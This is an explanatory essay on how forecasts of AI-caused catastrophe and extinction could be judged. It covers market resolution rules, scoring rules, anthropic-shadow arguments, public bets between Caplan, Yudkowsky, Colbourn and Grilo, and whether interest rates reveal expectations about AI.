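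The rules of Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause…*, which has a threshold of a million deaths, have a worse flaw. An incident counts only if the AI's operators could not reasonably have predicted its actions, and it does not count if they knew of the risk and ignored it. Anthropic's head of alignment science has publicly put the risk of extinction above 10%. If one of the company's systems killed a million people, a trader could argue that the deaths did not count because Anthropic had known of the risk.

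Other rules are so broad that they count events the prediction doesn't seem meant to cover. In a Manifold question on whether people will blame AI for 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035, the creator decided that deaths from self-driving cars count cumulatively, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If self-driving cars did a tenth of the driving and were four times as safe as human drivers, they would kill about 1,000 people a year while preventing about 3,000 deaths. In a Manifold question on extinction, a commenter noted that uploading everyone's mind to a computer would count as extinction because the rules refer to "biological humans".

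### Why count a catastrophe

The main reason to choose a lower threshold than extinction is that people would survive to judge the forecast. Forecasting platforms often define a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. Billions of people would be left to count the dead, investigate the cause and rule on the forecast. They could rule either way, so a forecast of 0% could be shown to be wrong.

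A catastrophe short of extinction would also be evidence about the risk of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues asked eight superforecasters how much the answers to various questions would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, taking into account how likely each answer was. The most informative question was about AI causing large-scale deaths and people responding badly. The result is unsurprising, though eight is a small group.

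A judge cannot reuse an old probability for the new threshold of a tenth of humanity dying, so Hubinger and Huang would both have to answer again. Extinction within a few years would also meet that threshold, so Hubinger's figure for the catastrophe must be at least as high as his figure for such an extinction, and it could be much higher. Huang's 0% for the end of the world does not imply any figure for the catastrophe.

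The lower threshold still misses many outcomes. A commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky argues under Manifold's 5% question that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. That would leave the market able to settle only the narrow case in which half a billion people die and Manifold keeps running. He thought this would most likely involve somebody using a weaker AI to create a pandemic, and asked whether that would count. If he is right, years without a catastrophe are not very reassuring about extinction, because the first catastrophe might kill everyone.

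Death counts also do not measure the irreversible loss of control that Christiano fears. McCaslin and colleagues tried to measure a small part of this by asking whether AI systems would shut people out of ordinary life by 2030. The answer would be yes if, for instance, AI systems kept at least 1% of a country's people from accessing their money for a year, or at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election. For comparison, they noted that American laws barring people with felony convictions from voting exclude about 2.5% of the voting-age population. Their rules do not specify whether an AI is "responsible" when it carries out a government's orders.

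### A forecast that official statistics can settle

Amodei has made one forecast that avoids most of these problems. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. The unemployment figure can be checked against the rate the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes every month, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI.

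Amodei's statement still needs clarifying before it can be checked, because "could" again leaves the probability open. Fortune (2026) also changed the claim by describing it as AI displacing half of entry-level knowledge *workers*. A displaced worker may find another job within a week, so that version could come true with little effect on unemployment. Unemployment statistics also don't identify a cause. A pandemic pushed unemployment to nearly 15% in April 2020, and another one would produce the predicted figure without showing that Amodei was right.

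The bureau does not publish a count of "entry-level white-collar jobs", so the jobs forecast needs a substitute measure. The number of young people in office and professional work is a fair one.

The unemployment forecast comes true if the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports a seasonally adjusted US unemployment rate of at least 10.0% for any month from June 2026 to May 2030. The judge uses the first published rate for each month and skips any month without one. The jobs forecast comes true if the average number of employed people aged 22 to 27 in managerial, professional and office occupations, over the year to May 2030, is at most half the average for the year to May 2025. Three labour economists, whom Amodei and a critic choose together, decide whether AI was the main cause.

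The rule about missing months covers cases like October 2025, when the bureau published no unemployment rate because a government shutdown had stopped the survey. The economists might well disagree about the cause, but both sides would accept the figures. The last of the monthly rates should come out in June 2030, half a year before Huang's deadline.

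## What survival past 2030 would and would not show

If Huang's deadline arrives and AI has caused no catastrophe, a judge can rule that the event did not happen. That doesn't settle how good the forecasts were, because a probability such as 10% is neither right nor wrong after a single outcome. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is clear, and the two usual ones are the Brier score and the logarithmic score.

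### Scoring the four forecasts

The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 10% scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does. Lower scores are better, and the worst possible score is 1.

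The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is again better. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster who said 10% gave the actual outcome a 90% chance and scores −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If the event happens, the score is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30.

| Forecast of catastrophe | Brier score if none comes | Logarithmic score if none comes | Brier score if one comes | Logarithmic score if one comes |
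|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | Infinite |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 3.00 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

Nobody in the September dispute gave 50% or 95% for 2030, but those rows show how bolder warnings would score. If no catastrophe comes, a forecast of 0% earns a perfect score, 10% comes very close, and 95% does terribly on both scores. The Brier scores for 0% and 10% differ by 0.01, the same penalty a weather forecaster gets for giving a 10% chance of rain on a day that stays dry.

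The two scores differ most when a forecaster gives 0% to an event that then happens. The Brier penalty is 1, only a little worse than the 0.81 for a forecast of 10%. The logarithmic penalty is infinite, because the logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero. A forecaster with a thousand perfect forecasts and one such error would have an excellent average Brier score of about 0.001, but their average logarithmic penalty would be infinite and would stay infinite however many later forecasts succeeded.

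Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters can expect their best result by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 10% and says so has an expected Brier score of 0.09 (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81). If the same person says 0% instead, the expected score is slightly worse, at 0.10. On the logarithmic score, the expected result is about 0.33 for saying 10% and infinite for saying 0%.

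### The trouble with exactly zero

The British statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything except a logical truth or falsehood. He named this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley wanted people to leave perhaps one chance in a million even for the moon being made of green cheese, because anyone who gave it a probability of 0 would remain unconvinced if astronauts brought back samples of the cheese.

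The advice follows from Bayes's theorem, which says that the odds after seeing some evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the evidence if one view is true divided by its probability if the other is. Suppose that in 2029 AI systems seized the power grids of several countries, and that this was a million times as likely if extinction was coming as if it wasn't. Someone who had put the chance of extinction at one in a million would now put it at about one in two, but someone who had put it at exactly zero would not change their estimate, because a million times zero is zero.

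Taken literally, Huang's "0%" breaks Lindley's rule, but he probably meant that the risk is negligible, since Hong reported that Huang also called safety concerns legitimate. Dina calls zero "a strong number" and notes that AI companies avoid it in their own safety documents, where they estimate risks and specify which abilities would make a model dangerous. Part of this contrast, though not all of it, comes from comparing technical documents with a television interview.

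"Negligible" still has to be turned into a number before it can be scored. A probability of 0.4% rounds to 0%, but for extinction it means about 33 million expected deaths, which few people would call negligible. A charitable reading of Huang should therefore use a much lower number, perhaps one in a million. He would lose almost nothing by giving that number instead of 0%, because his scores would be the same to five decimal places if no catastrophe came. If one did, his logarithmic score would be 13.8, which is very bad, instead of infinity.

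### How far a quiet 2030 should change minds

The likelihood ratio measures how much survival should shift an observer's belief between two views. Suppose she starts with even odds between one view that puts the risk of extinction by a certain date at 0% and another that puts it at 10%. If humanity survives past that date, the outcome was certain on the first view and had a 90% chance on the second, so the ratio is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11. Her confidence in the 0% view should rise from 50% to about 53%.

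The same calculation gives larger shifts against bolder forecasts. The likelihood ratio is 2 against a 50% forecast, which raises her confidence in the 0% forecast to 67%, and 20 against a 95% forecast, which raises it to 95%. The logarithmic scores give the same information, because the gap between two forecasters' scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The 95% forecast's score of 3.00, for example, is the logarithm of 20.

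If she had started with equal confidence in all four forecasts, 25% each, survival would leave her with about 41% on the 0% view, 37% on 10%, 20% on 50%, and 2% on 95%. She could nearly rule out the 95% forecast, but the 0% and 10% views would remain almost tied. Between those two, her starting point matters more than the evidence, because survival is almost as likely under one as under the other. Someone sceptical of Huang who began with 20% on the 0% view and 80% on the 10% view would finish with 22% on the 0% view.

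Strong evidence against 10% forecasts of doom would require surviving many of them. Scientists often treat odds of about 20 to 1 as respectable, and reaching them would take 29 independent survivals, since the chance of surviving all 29 would be about 1 in 21 (0.9 to the power of 29) if the forecasts were right. If each forecast covered a decade, the test would last until the 24th century. The decades also would not be independent. If developers found a lasting way to control AI in the 2030s, survival in later decades would mostly reflect that one success. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from predictions that come due earlier and in larger numbers.

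### Converting a decade into a date

Even the shift to 53% overstates how much can be learned about Hubinger's forecast by 2030, because his 10% covers the period to September 2036. Comparing it with Huang's forecast requires estimating how much of that 10% falls before Huang's deadline.

If the risk is the same every year, the chance of surviving *t* years is 0.9 to the power of *t*/10, and the yearly risk is about 1.05%. The end of 2029 is 3.31 years after Hubinger's post, so the total risk by then is about 3.4%, rising to about 4.4% by the end of 2030. Both totals are minimums, because Hubinger said "more than" 10%.

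Chen's headline of a 10% chance by 2030 overstated Hubinger's forecast. At a constant yearly risk, 10% by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% by September 2036, more than twice the minimum Hubinger gave.

He probably does not believe the risk is constant, since he called the risk from current models "low", according to The New Indian Express' *AI could kill us by decade-end* (2026). If the risk grows as AI improves, the total for the decade stays at 10%, but more of it falls in the later years. The table compares a constant risk with two simple patterns of growth. Its last column shows the remaining risk for someone alive on 1 January 2031.

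| How the risk changes | By the end of 2029 | By the end of 2030 | From 2031 to September 2036, given survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same every year | 3.4% | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| Rises steadily from zero | 1.1% | 1.9% | 8.2% |
| Doubles every two years | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.9% |

If the risk is constant, surviving past 2030 would raise an observer's confidence in Huang's 0% estimate from 50% to about 51%. If the risk doubles every two years, that confidence would rise by about a third of a percentage point. On January 1, 2031, Hubinger could still give a 9% chance of extinction by September 2036 without contradicting his earlier forecast or moving its deadline, which he chose in 2026.

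The risk could also come early. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people die in mid-2030. Someone who found that timetable likely might estimate a risk above 4.4% through the end of 2030 and a much lower risk in the years after. We can't tell from the arithmetic which of these patterns Hubinger has in mind.

### Only survivors can keep score

If everyone dies, nobody will be left to calculate the scores on the right-hand side of the scoring table, including Huang's infinite penalty and the nearly perfect score of the forecaster who said 95%. Any verdict on an extinction forecast after its deadline will therefore be that extinction did not happen.

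A proper scoring rule normally rewards honest forecasts, but it can't do so when nobody would survive to score the wrong ones. Someone who believes the risk is 10% expects to score best by saying so only because a false forecast of 0% would sometimes bring a heavy penalty. Extinction would leave nobody to impose that penalty, so any published score will be 0.01 for the honest forecast and a perfect 0 for the false one. A forecaster who cared only about a public record should therefore say 0% whatever the evidence. Huang may well be sincere, but a perfect score in 2031 would not help to show it.

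If nobody can observe the bad outcome, observing the good one may not be evidence at all, and the shifts to 53%, 67% and 95% may all be mistakes.

### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes an argument of this kind about natural disasters. Scientists estimate how often asteroids strike or supervolcanoes erupt partly by counting traces of past events. But a disaster that had wiped out our ancestors could not appear in our records, because we would not be here to read them. The "anthropic shadow" is the part of possible history that no observer can see for this reason.

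Their simplest model has two numbers. P is the chance that a disaster happens in some period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives if it does. They try P = 50% and Q = 10%. With those values, out of a thousand planets like Earth, 500 would avoid the disaster, and people would survive it on 50 of the other 500. Observers would therefore live on 550 planets, and 50 of those, or one in eleven, would have a disaster in their past. Observers who took that frequency as the true chance would estimate P at about 9% instead of 50%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

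The error grows as Q shrinks. When a disaster is sure to kill everyone, no observer will ever find one in the past, however common such disasters are. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for such events. They applied this to the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees, who had argued that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Under the shadow argument, this record does not show that colliders are safe, because nobody could have observed anything else.

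In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom had looked for evidence that would avoid the problem. If events that sterilise whole regions of space were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before such an event struck. Earth formed rather late, which suggests that these events are rare.

Ćirković and colleagues focused on natural dangers and thought that we can generally learn little about human-made ones from deep history. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the blog Cold Button Issues, applied their idea directly to predictions of doom. Sceptics like to list the prophets who wrongly announced the end of the world. The blogger replied that, for all we know, "doomsday preachers may be great at their job," because people can only notice the failures.

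Applied to 2030, the argument would make survival worthless as evidence. People in 2031 would be alive whether the risk had been 0%, 10% or 95%, so the likelihood ratio between any two of those estimates would be 1, and an observer who started at even odds would stay there. Survival would not count in Huang's favor, but it also would not count against somebody who predicted extinction with 95% confidence every year for a century, which is hard to accept.

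### The case against the shadow

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the bias does not exist. He accepts the arithmetic about the 550 planets. If the true chance of a disaster is 50%, survivors will tend to find too few disasters in their past. But real observers have to infer the chance, and their survival is itself evidence that it is low. Correcting for the low count of disasters raises the estimate, and taking survival into account lowers it. The two effects cancel out, so over a long record the observed frequency is a good guide. Thomas thinks the shadow argument goes wrong by leaving out the evidence from survival, which he compares to judging a patient from a test result without asking how common the disease is.

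In his main example, Jack lives on Earth, where eruptions might have killed everyone, and Jill lives on Mars, where she was never in danger. Jill sees that Earth still has people, and she can treat this as evidence that eruptions that deadly are rare. Jack knows the same facts about Earth's history. The only thing he knows that she doesn't is that he is Jack and not Jill, which seems irrelevant to volcanoes, so he should reach the same conclusion. It doesn't matter that he could not have observed the alternative, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have.

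A commenter on the Cold Button Issues post reached a similar result with a coin. Suppose people flip a biased coin many times, and each head might turn a blue tile red. Those who still have a blue tile at the end will have seen fewer heads than average, yet their best estimate of the bias is still the share of heads they counted. Another commenter objected that extinction is more like an assassin who kills everyone about to get more heads than average. In that case, survivors should raise their estimates. But the assassin has to know the coin's true bias to choose his victims, so survivors can learn something about the bias from being alive that they can't learn from the count of heads. Whether a volcano kills people doesn't depend on how its eruptions compare with its true average rate, and the same would be true of a dangerous AI.

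The shadow argument is weaker still for a forecast about the near future. Thomas imagines a researcher who finds ten people aged 100 who all eat a Mediterranean diet. Their long lives are weak evidence for the diet, because he chose them for having reached 100. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence. Anyone reading Hubinger's forecast in 2026 is like the researcher who picked young people. The forecast and the reader both exist before the dangerous years begin, and the reader can decide now how much to change her mind if she is alive in 2031.

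Thomas's argument rests on a disputed step. Some philosophers start from an imaginary person who doesn't yet know who or when he is. If the world might contain either 10 people or 100, he is ten times as likely to be a particular person in the smaller world, so learning that he is that person is evidence for the smaller world. This kind of reasoning leads to the "doomsday argument", according to which humanity is more likely to end early than it seems. Thomas replies that our ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on puzzles about a person who has no idea who he is. His view seems better, because without it even a coin toss would need special treatment whenever the result affected how many people would later exist.

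If Thomas is right, the shifts worked out above stand, and survival would count heavily against a 95% forecast for 2030 relative to a 0% one. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, survival would not count against the 95% forecast at all. The choice between these views hardly matters for the dispute between Huang and Hubinger, since an observer who began evenly divided would end at 51% on Thomas's view and 50% on theirs. It also matters little for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because humanity would survive it, so Q is 1 in their model and the correction disappears.

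Optimists cannot use Thomas's conclusion to cite humanity's long past as evidence against the warnings about AI. He discusses an estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who took our species to be 200,000 years old. Survival for that long is roughly a million times more likely if the natural extinction rate is about one in 100 million a year than if it is seven in 100,000. But people had no computers for almost all of that time, so the record is evidence about asteroids and volcanoes, not superintelligence.

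Any near misses before the end of 2030 would matter too. Thomas's result covers events that might have killed everyone but did not, and he thinks their frequency is a fair guide to the future. Suppose humanity survived three AI incidents between now and the end of 2030, each with a 10% chance of causing extinction. Huang's forecast would have come true, but if such incidents continued at the same rate, the chance of extinction over the following four years or so would be about one in four.

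## Bets and prediction markets on human extinction

A forecaster who bets and is wrong loses money instead of getting a poor score, but an ordinary bet on extinction fails for the same reason that scoring does. Suppose Huang and a pessimist each stake $100 on whether humanity will be alive on 1 January 2030. Huang takes the money if it is, but if it isn't, the pessimist and everyone who could pay her are dead. She can only lose, so she should refuse the bet however sure she is that humanity will be extinct by then.

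Someone who bets on human extinction could not collect her winnings afterwards, so the optimist usually pays her in advance. She repays a larger sum if people are still alive at the deadline. If she is right, she has had the use of the money and never has to repay it.

### The Caplan-Yudkowsky bet

Bryan Caplan, an American economist known for winning his public bets, made the best-known bet on human extinction with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned AI" has not ended the world before midnight GMT at the start of 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017).

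The detailed terms favour Caplan in most unclear cases. He wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth, even if a disaster has left only a few hundred. He also wins if a person with full control of an AI deliberately uses it to end the world in a specific way, but not if someone simply builds an AI and releases it. If an AI has secretly taken over but life seems normal, Yudkowsky still has to pay. If Yudkowsky dies, the debt passes to his main heir, provided the heir inherits more than $200. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people die in mid-2030, a few months after the bet's deadline, so Yudkowsky would lose even if events followed that scenario.

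Doubling your money after inflation over 13 years takes a real return of about 5.5% a year. Caplan therefore described the bet as mainly a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but vastly more likely than doomsday.

Interest also affects what the bet shows about Yudkowsky. If *r* is the real interest rate and *T* is the number of years to the deadline, $100 now is worth 100 × (1 + *r*)^*T* in 2030 dollars. If *p* is the chance that AI ends the world first, he expects to repay (1 − *p*) × 200. He breaks even when *p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^*T* / 2, which is 50% with no interest, about 35% at 2% interest, and about 6% at 5%. Someone who badly wanted $100 in 2017 could have accepted these terms while thinking doom quite unlikely.

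Yudkowsky played down the bet in the comments. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one on a Go match between a computer and a champion and the other on the presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky thought it would be funny to exploit Caplan's winning streak by getting him to bet on the survival of the world. He wrote that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", though he admitted people might read something into his choice of 2030. The bet is therefore a poor test of Yudkowsky's forecasting, even if Caplan collects his $200.

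A reader with the username entirelyuseless described an older bet that is closer to Yudkowsky's real position. The reader paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a nonaligned superintelligence and the world survives. The bet has no deadline, like Yudkowsky's claim that such a machine would kill everyone.

### Greg Colbourn's bets

Nobody else accepted Caplan's terms for nine years. Then, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan announced that Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports the campaign group PauseAI, had accepted them. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan noted that he would double his money in under 4 years instead of nearly 13.

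Colbourn had made a larger bet two years earlier with Vasco Grilo, who mainly wants to raise money for animal welfare. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) puts the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. He gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028.

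All three bets are still open. The table shows how much the optimist earns from each bet if he wins and is paid, and the probability of extinction at which the pessimist breaks even.

| Bet | Optimist's real return | Break-even, no interest | Break-even, 2% interest | Break-even, 5% interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 to 2030 | 5.5% a year | 50% | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 to 2028 | 21% a year | 50% | 46% | 40% |
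| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 to 2030 | At least 19% a year | 50% | At least 46% | At least 39% |

Colbourn's bets are short, so interest matters much less, and on financial grounds alone only someone who thinks extinction is about as likely as not should accept them. When he made the bet with Grilo, Colbourn did put the chance that he would never have to repay it at about 50%.

But Colbourn had other reasons to bet. He wanted to show how seriously he takes the danger, and he thought money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do more than twice as much good as the same amount in 2028. He also expected his investments to more than double if humanity survived. One commenter objected that bets become a worse guide to people's beliefs when some bettors accept bad odds for publicity. Colbourn replied that he did not think the odds were bad.

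### Loans, collateral and small stakes

The economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's 2017 post how the bet differed from any other loan, and whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. Extinction would cancel a bank loan as well as the bet, so a pessimist should choose whichever is cheaper, however likely she thinks doom is. Zach Stein-Perlman made the same point about Colbourn's bet with Grilo. He thought Colbourn could borrow €10,000 at a high rate and repay about €15,000, well below the €20,000 plus inflation that Colbourn had promised.

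Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him because he has no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but that rate might rise and he might lose the collateral. At a steady 10% he would owe about €14,200 by January 2028, so he is probably paying several thousand euros for the publicity. Sumner accepted publicity as a reason to bet, and thought it was fine for two prominent intellectuals to go on record in a way that people would notice.

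The optimist has a different worry: the pessimist may not repay the money. Someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save, and so may be unable to repay. Colbourn looked into using his house as security, but was told that a court probably would not enforce the contract. He could place the full repayment with a third party, but tying up €20,000 to receive €10,000 would defeat the purpose of paying him in advance. Grilo relied on Colbourn's reputation instead. He calculated that he needed to recover only 60% of the debt to do as well as he would in the stock market, and he expected to recover about 90%.

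Small stakes avoid most of that risk, but they make a bet less informative. Losing $100 over 13 years is no hardship for either Caplan or Yudkowsky, as one of Caplan's readers complained. Colbourn has offered to bet up to $250,000, and says he could sell a rental property to pay if he lost. He would prefer an opponent who dismisses the danger entirely, but most of the offers he described in 2024 came from people who share some of his concerns.

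Caplan argues that people who predict doom don't act as if they believe it. He says he has never met one who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, which he thinks they obviously would if they were serious. This is a reasonable challenge to someone who thinks extinction by 2030 is more likely than not, but not to Hubinger. If his minimum of 10% by September 2036 is spread evenly over the decade, about 3 percentage points fall between December 2026 and the end of 2029. For every $100 he received now, he should promise to repay at most $103 plus interest, and Caplan wants $200 back. Turning Caplan down would therefore be consistent with Hubinger's forecast.

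The same calculation shows why a bet could hardly distinguish Hubinger's view from Huang's. Huang should accept any repayment over $100 plus interest, so they could agree on a price, but they would be negotiating over only $3, and the risk that one of them forgot to pay would matter more than the risk of extinction.

Some people have therefore bet on events that both sides would live to see. In September 2025 Grilo bet the forecaster David Manheim $2,000 that US unemployment in 2027 would be below 8%. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a $5,000 bet between Caplan and Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins if AI dramatically changes the world economy, for better or worse, by the end of 2044, and Caplan himself judges whether this has plausibly happened. Someone worried about extinction could also bet that governments will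 restrict AI, because she expects to be alive to collect if they do. These bets are easier to settle, but none of them gives a probability of extinction.

### Prices on prediction markets

On a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. A share that pays $1 and costs 5 cents implies a 5% chance if traders value money equally in every outcome and don't mind waiting for it, but neither condition holds for markets on human extinction.

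The available prices for 2030 come from tiny play-money markets. In February 2026, traders on Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* gave a 3% chance to 2030, the earliest date on offer. In March 2025, the price on Manifold's question about AI killing more than 5% of humanity before 2030 was 5%. The second event would kill over 400 million people, so it should be much less likely than the first. Only the first market requires the AI to act unexpectedly, which could explain its lower price, but the more likely explanation is that only a handful of people traded on either.

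Larger groups disagree about the longer term. In June 2026, a Manifold market by James Dillard with 814 traders gave a 14% chance that AI will wipe out humanity before 2100. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, who do not bet money, gave a 2% chance on will_aldred's question that AI will reduce the population below 5,000 by the same date. They also gave a 2% chance of extinction within five years of AGI. Their median date for the last human death, if AI does cause extinction before 2300, was 2046, and the middle half of their forecast ran from May 2033 to 2086. Together, these forecasts imply a chance of well under 1% that AI will cause extinction by the spring of 2033.

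Forecasts on a single site can also contradict each other. On Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, a trader called jack multiplied five Metaculus estimates, from the arrival of weak AGI to the extinction of any survivors of a catastrophe, and got a 3.6% chance of extinction this decade (0.5 × 0.48 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.4). Metaculus users at the time gave only a 1.4% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100. He also noticed that the market on extinction from all causes had a lower price than one on AI wiping out humanity. Traders seeking a profit would normally correct such a contradiction, but here they would have to wait years for the profit and might never receive it.

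The delay before a bet pays out can by itself make a market greatly overstate the chance of extinction. Suppose a real-money site sells a share that pays $1 if humanity is alive at the end of 2029, and a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere. In December 2026 the share is worth about 89 cents to her (1 / 1.04^3.07), even if she is certain that humanity will survive. The prices of the two sides normally add up to $1, so the extinction share could trade at 11 cents, and a newspaper might report an 11% chance of extinction even though no trader believed it. She could push that price down by buying more survival shares, but she would earn less than she could elsewhere. With extinction at 3 cents, a survival share costs 97 cents and earns only about 1% a year. A site could remove most of this distortion by paying interest on the money that traders leave in their bets.

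The other distortion lowers the price, because nobody would be alive to collect on an extinction share. Traders can profit from one only by selling it before the deadline, so its price depends on how frightened they expect other traders to become. A price of 5% could come from people who are sure of survival but won't tie up their money to bet on it, or from people who think the danger is much greater than 5% but see no point in buying.

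Play money doesn't solve either problem, because traders can still use it for bets that pay out sooner. A comment on Kendiukhov, in *AI Doom Markets*, calls many of these markets "mana-weighted polls" (mana is Manifold's currency). That seems right, so the 14% and the 2% are best read as surveys of different groups.

*Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* suggests betting on smaller AI disasters instead of extinction, so that traders could collect. Plagues, wars and financial crises all tend to include a few events far larger than the rest, so traders might be able to estimate how likely an enormous AI disaster is from the number of moderate ones. But this works only if the worst AI disaster is a bigger version of the smaller ones, and Yudkowsky expects the first really large one to kill everybody.

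### Interest rates as a forecast

Bond markets are much larger than any prediction market, and some economists think they reflect expectations about AI. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that people save less if they expect to die or become far richer soon. If many people expected AI to cause either outcome, they would lend less and real interest rates would rise.

They summarise this in a standard formula, *r* = *ρ* + *σg*. Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate of the economy. *ρ* measures how much people discount the future, partly because they might die, and *σ* measures how much they want their spending to stay steady over time. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, 2% growth gives a real interest rate of 3%, and the 30% growth that some researchers expect from advanced AI gives 31%.

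Most of the evidence on how people respond to danger concerns risks to individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Chow and colleagues found almost no research on whether the risk of human extinction affects interest rates.

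They then put forecasts about AI into a model. It gave a 30-year real interest rate of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI (AI that causes either extinction or explosive growth). A 50% chance of such AI by 2032 added 6.5 percentage points to that rate, and a 50% chance by 2027 added 13. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, and real rates in their data had never exceeded 5%. They concluded that investors were decisively rejecting the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years.

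The argument is much weaker when the forecast is about extinction alone. Hubinger's minimum extinction risk is roughly 1% a year if the risk is constant, which adds about one percentage point to the real rate in the formula. The 30-year rate rose by twice that much during 2022, probably because of inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy, so an extra point for AI could easily go unnoticed. The model's predicted rates are also similar for disaster and prosperity. Raising the chance that transformative AI is misaligned from 0% to 100% changes the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

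Critics doubt that investors have thought about the question. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the post, *AGI and the EMH* (the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect all public information), argued that bond traders have no probability for transformative AI in mind. Under a companion post, *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, another reader argued that competition might not fix this, because no analyst will earn money by finding out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% when the most useful advice that could follow is to spend more now.

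Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, replying that an investor can bet on rates rising and profit when other people become worried, unless extinction comes overnight. Christiano has said that he has made such a bet against 30-year US government bonds. Anyone who thinks rates are too low can also borrow. But Christiano's bet pays only if other savers change their minds while there is still time to spend the money, and no single borrower can move a market this size. Low rates in 2022 are decent evidence that most savers did not expect AI to transform their lives soon, but weak evidence that they had good reasons for this view.

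It is unclear whether interest rates should rise or fall. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, who built a model with different kinds of household. In the model, when AI takes over most human work, growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In an earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca showed how a race to own wealth before AI arrives could push rates up without any risk of extinction.

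Recent data fit the formula badly. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner. Under the formula, yields should have risen if investors had taken those releases as signs of either explosive growth or approaching extinction.

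Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether a change in the perceived risk of extinction could alone explain the drop in yields. Extinction would make every bond worthless, so a change in its probability should affect the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds in the same proportion. The ratio between those prices shifted for long-term bonds, so something else must also have affected them. Investors may have expected consumption to grow more slowly, or AI may have enriched people who like to hold safe assets. In one simple version of their model, a fall of about 0.1 percentage points per release in the perceived yearly chance of an "extreme outcome" could account for the average drop in yields. That term covers both human extinction and a world so rich that nobody needs to save.

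## Testing forecasters on predictions that come due earlier

Bets and bond yields give little evidence about extinction, so anyone who wants to judge Huang and Hubinger before their deadlines has to grade interim predictions, which come from the same forecaster or follow from the same view but come due sooner. The grader lists the events that a view implies will happen before the deadline, checks which of them occur, and then asks how much the results should change anyone's mind about the final claim.

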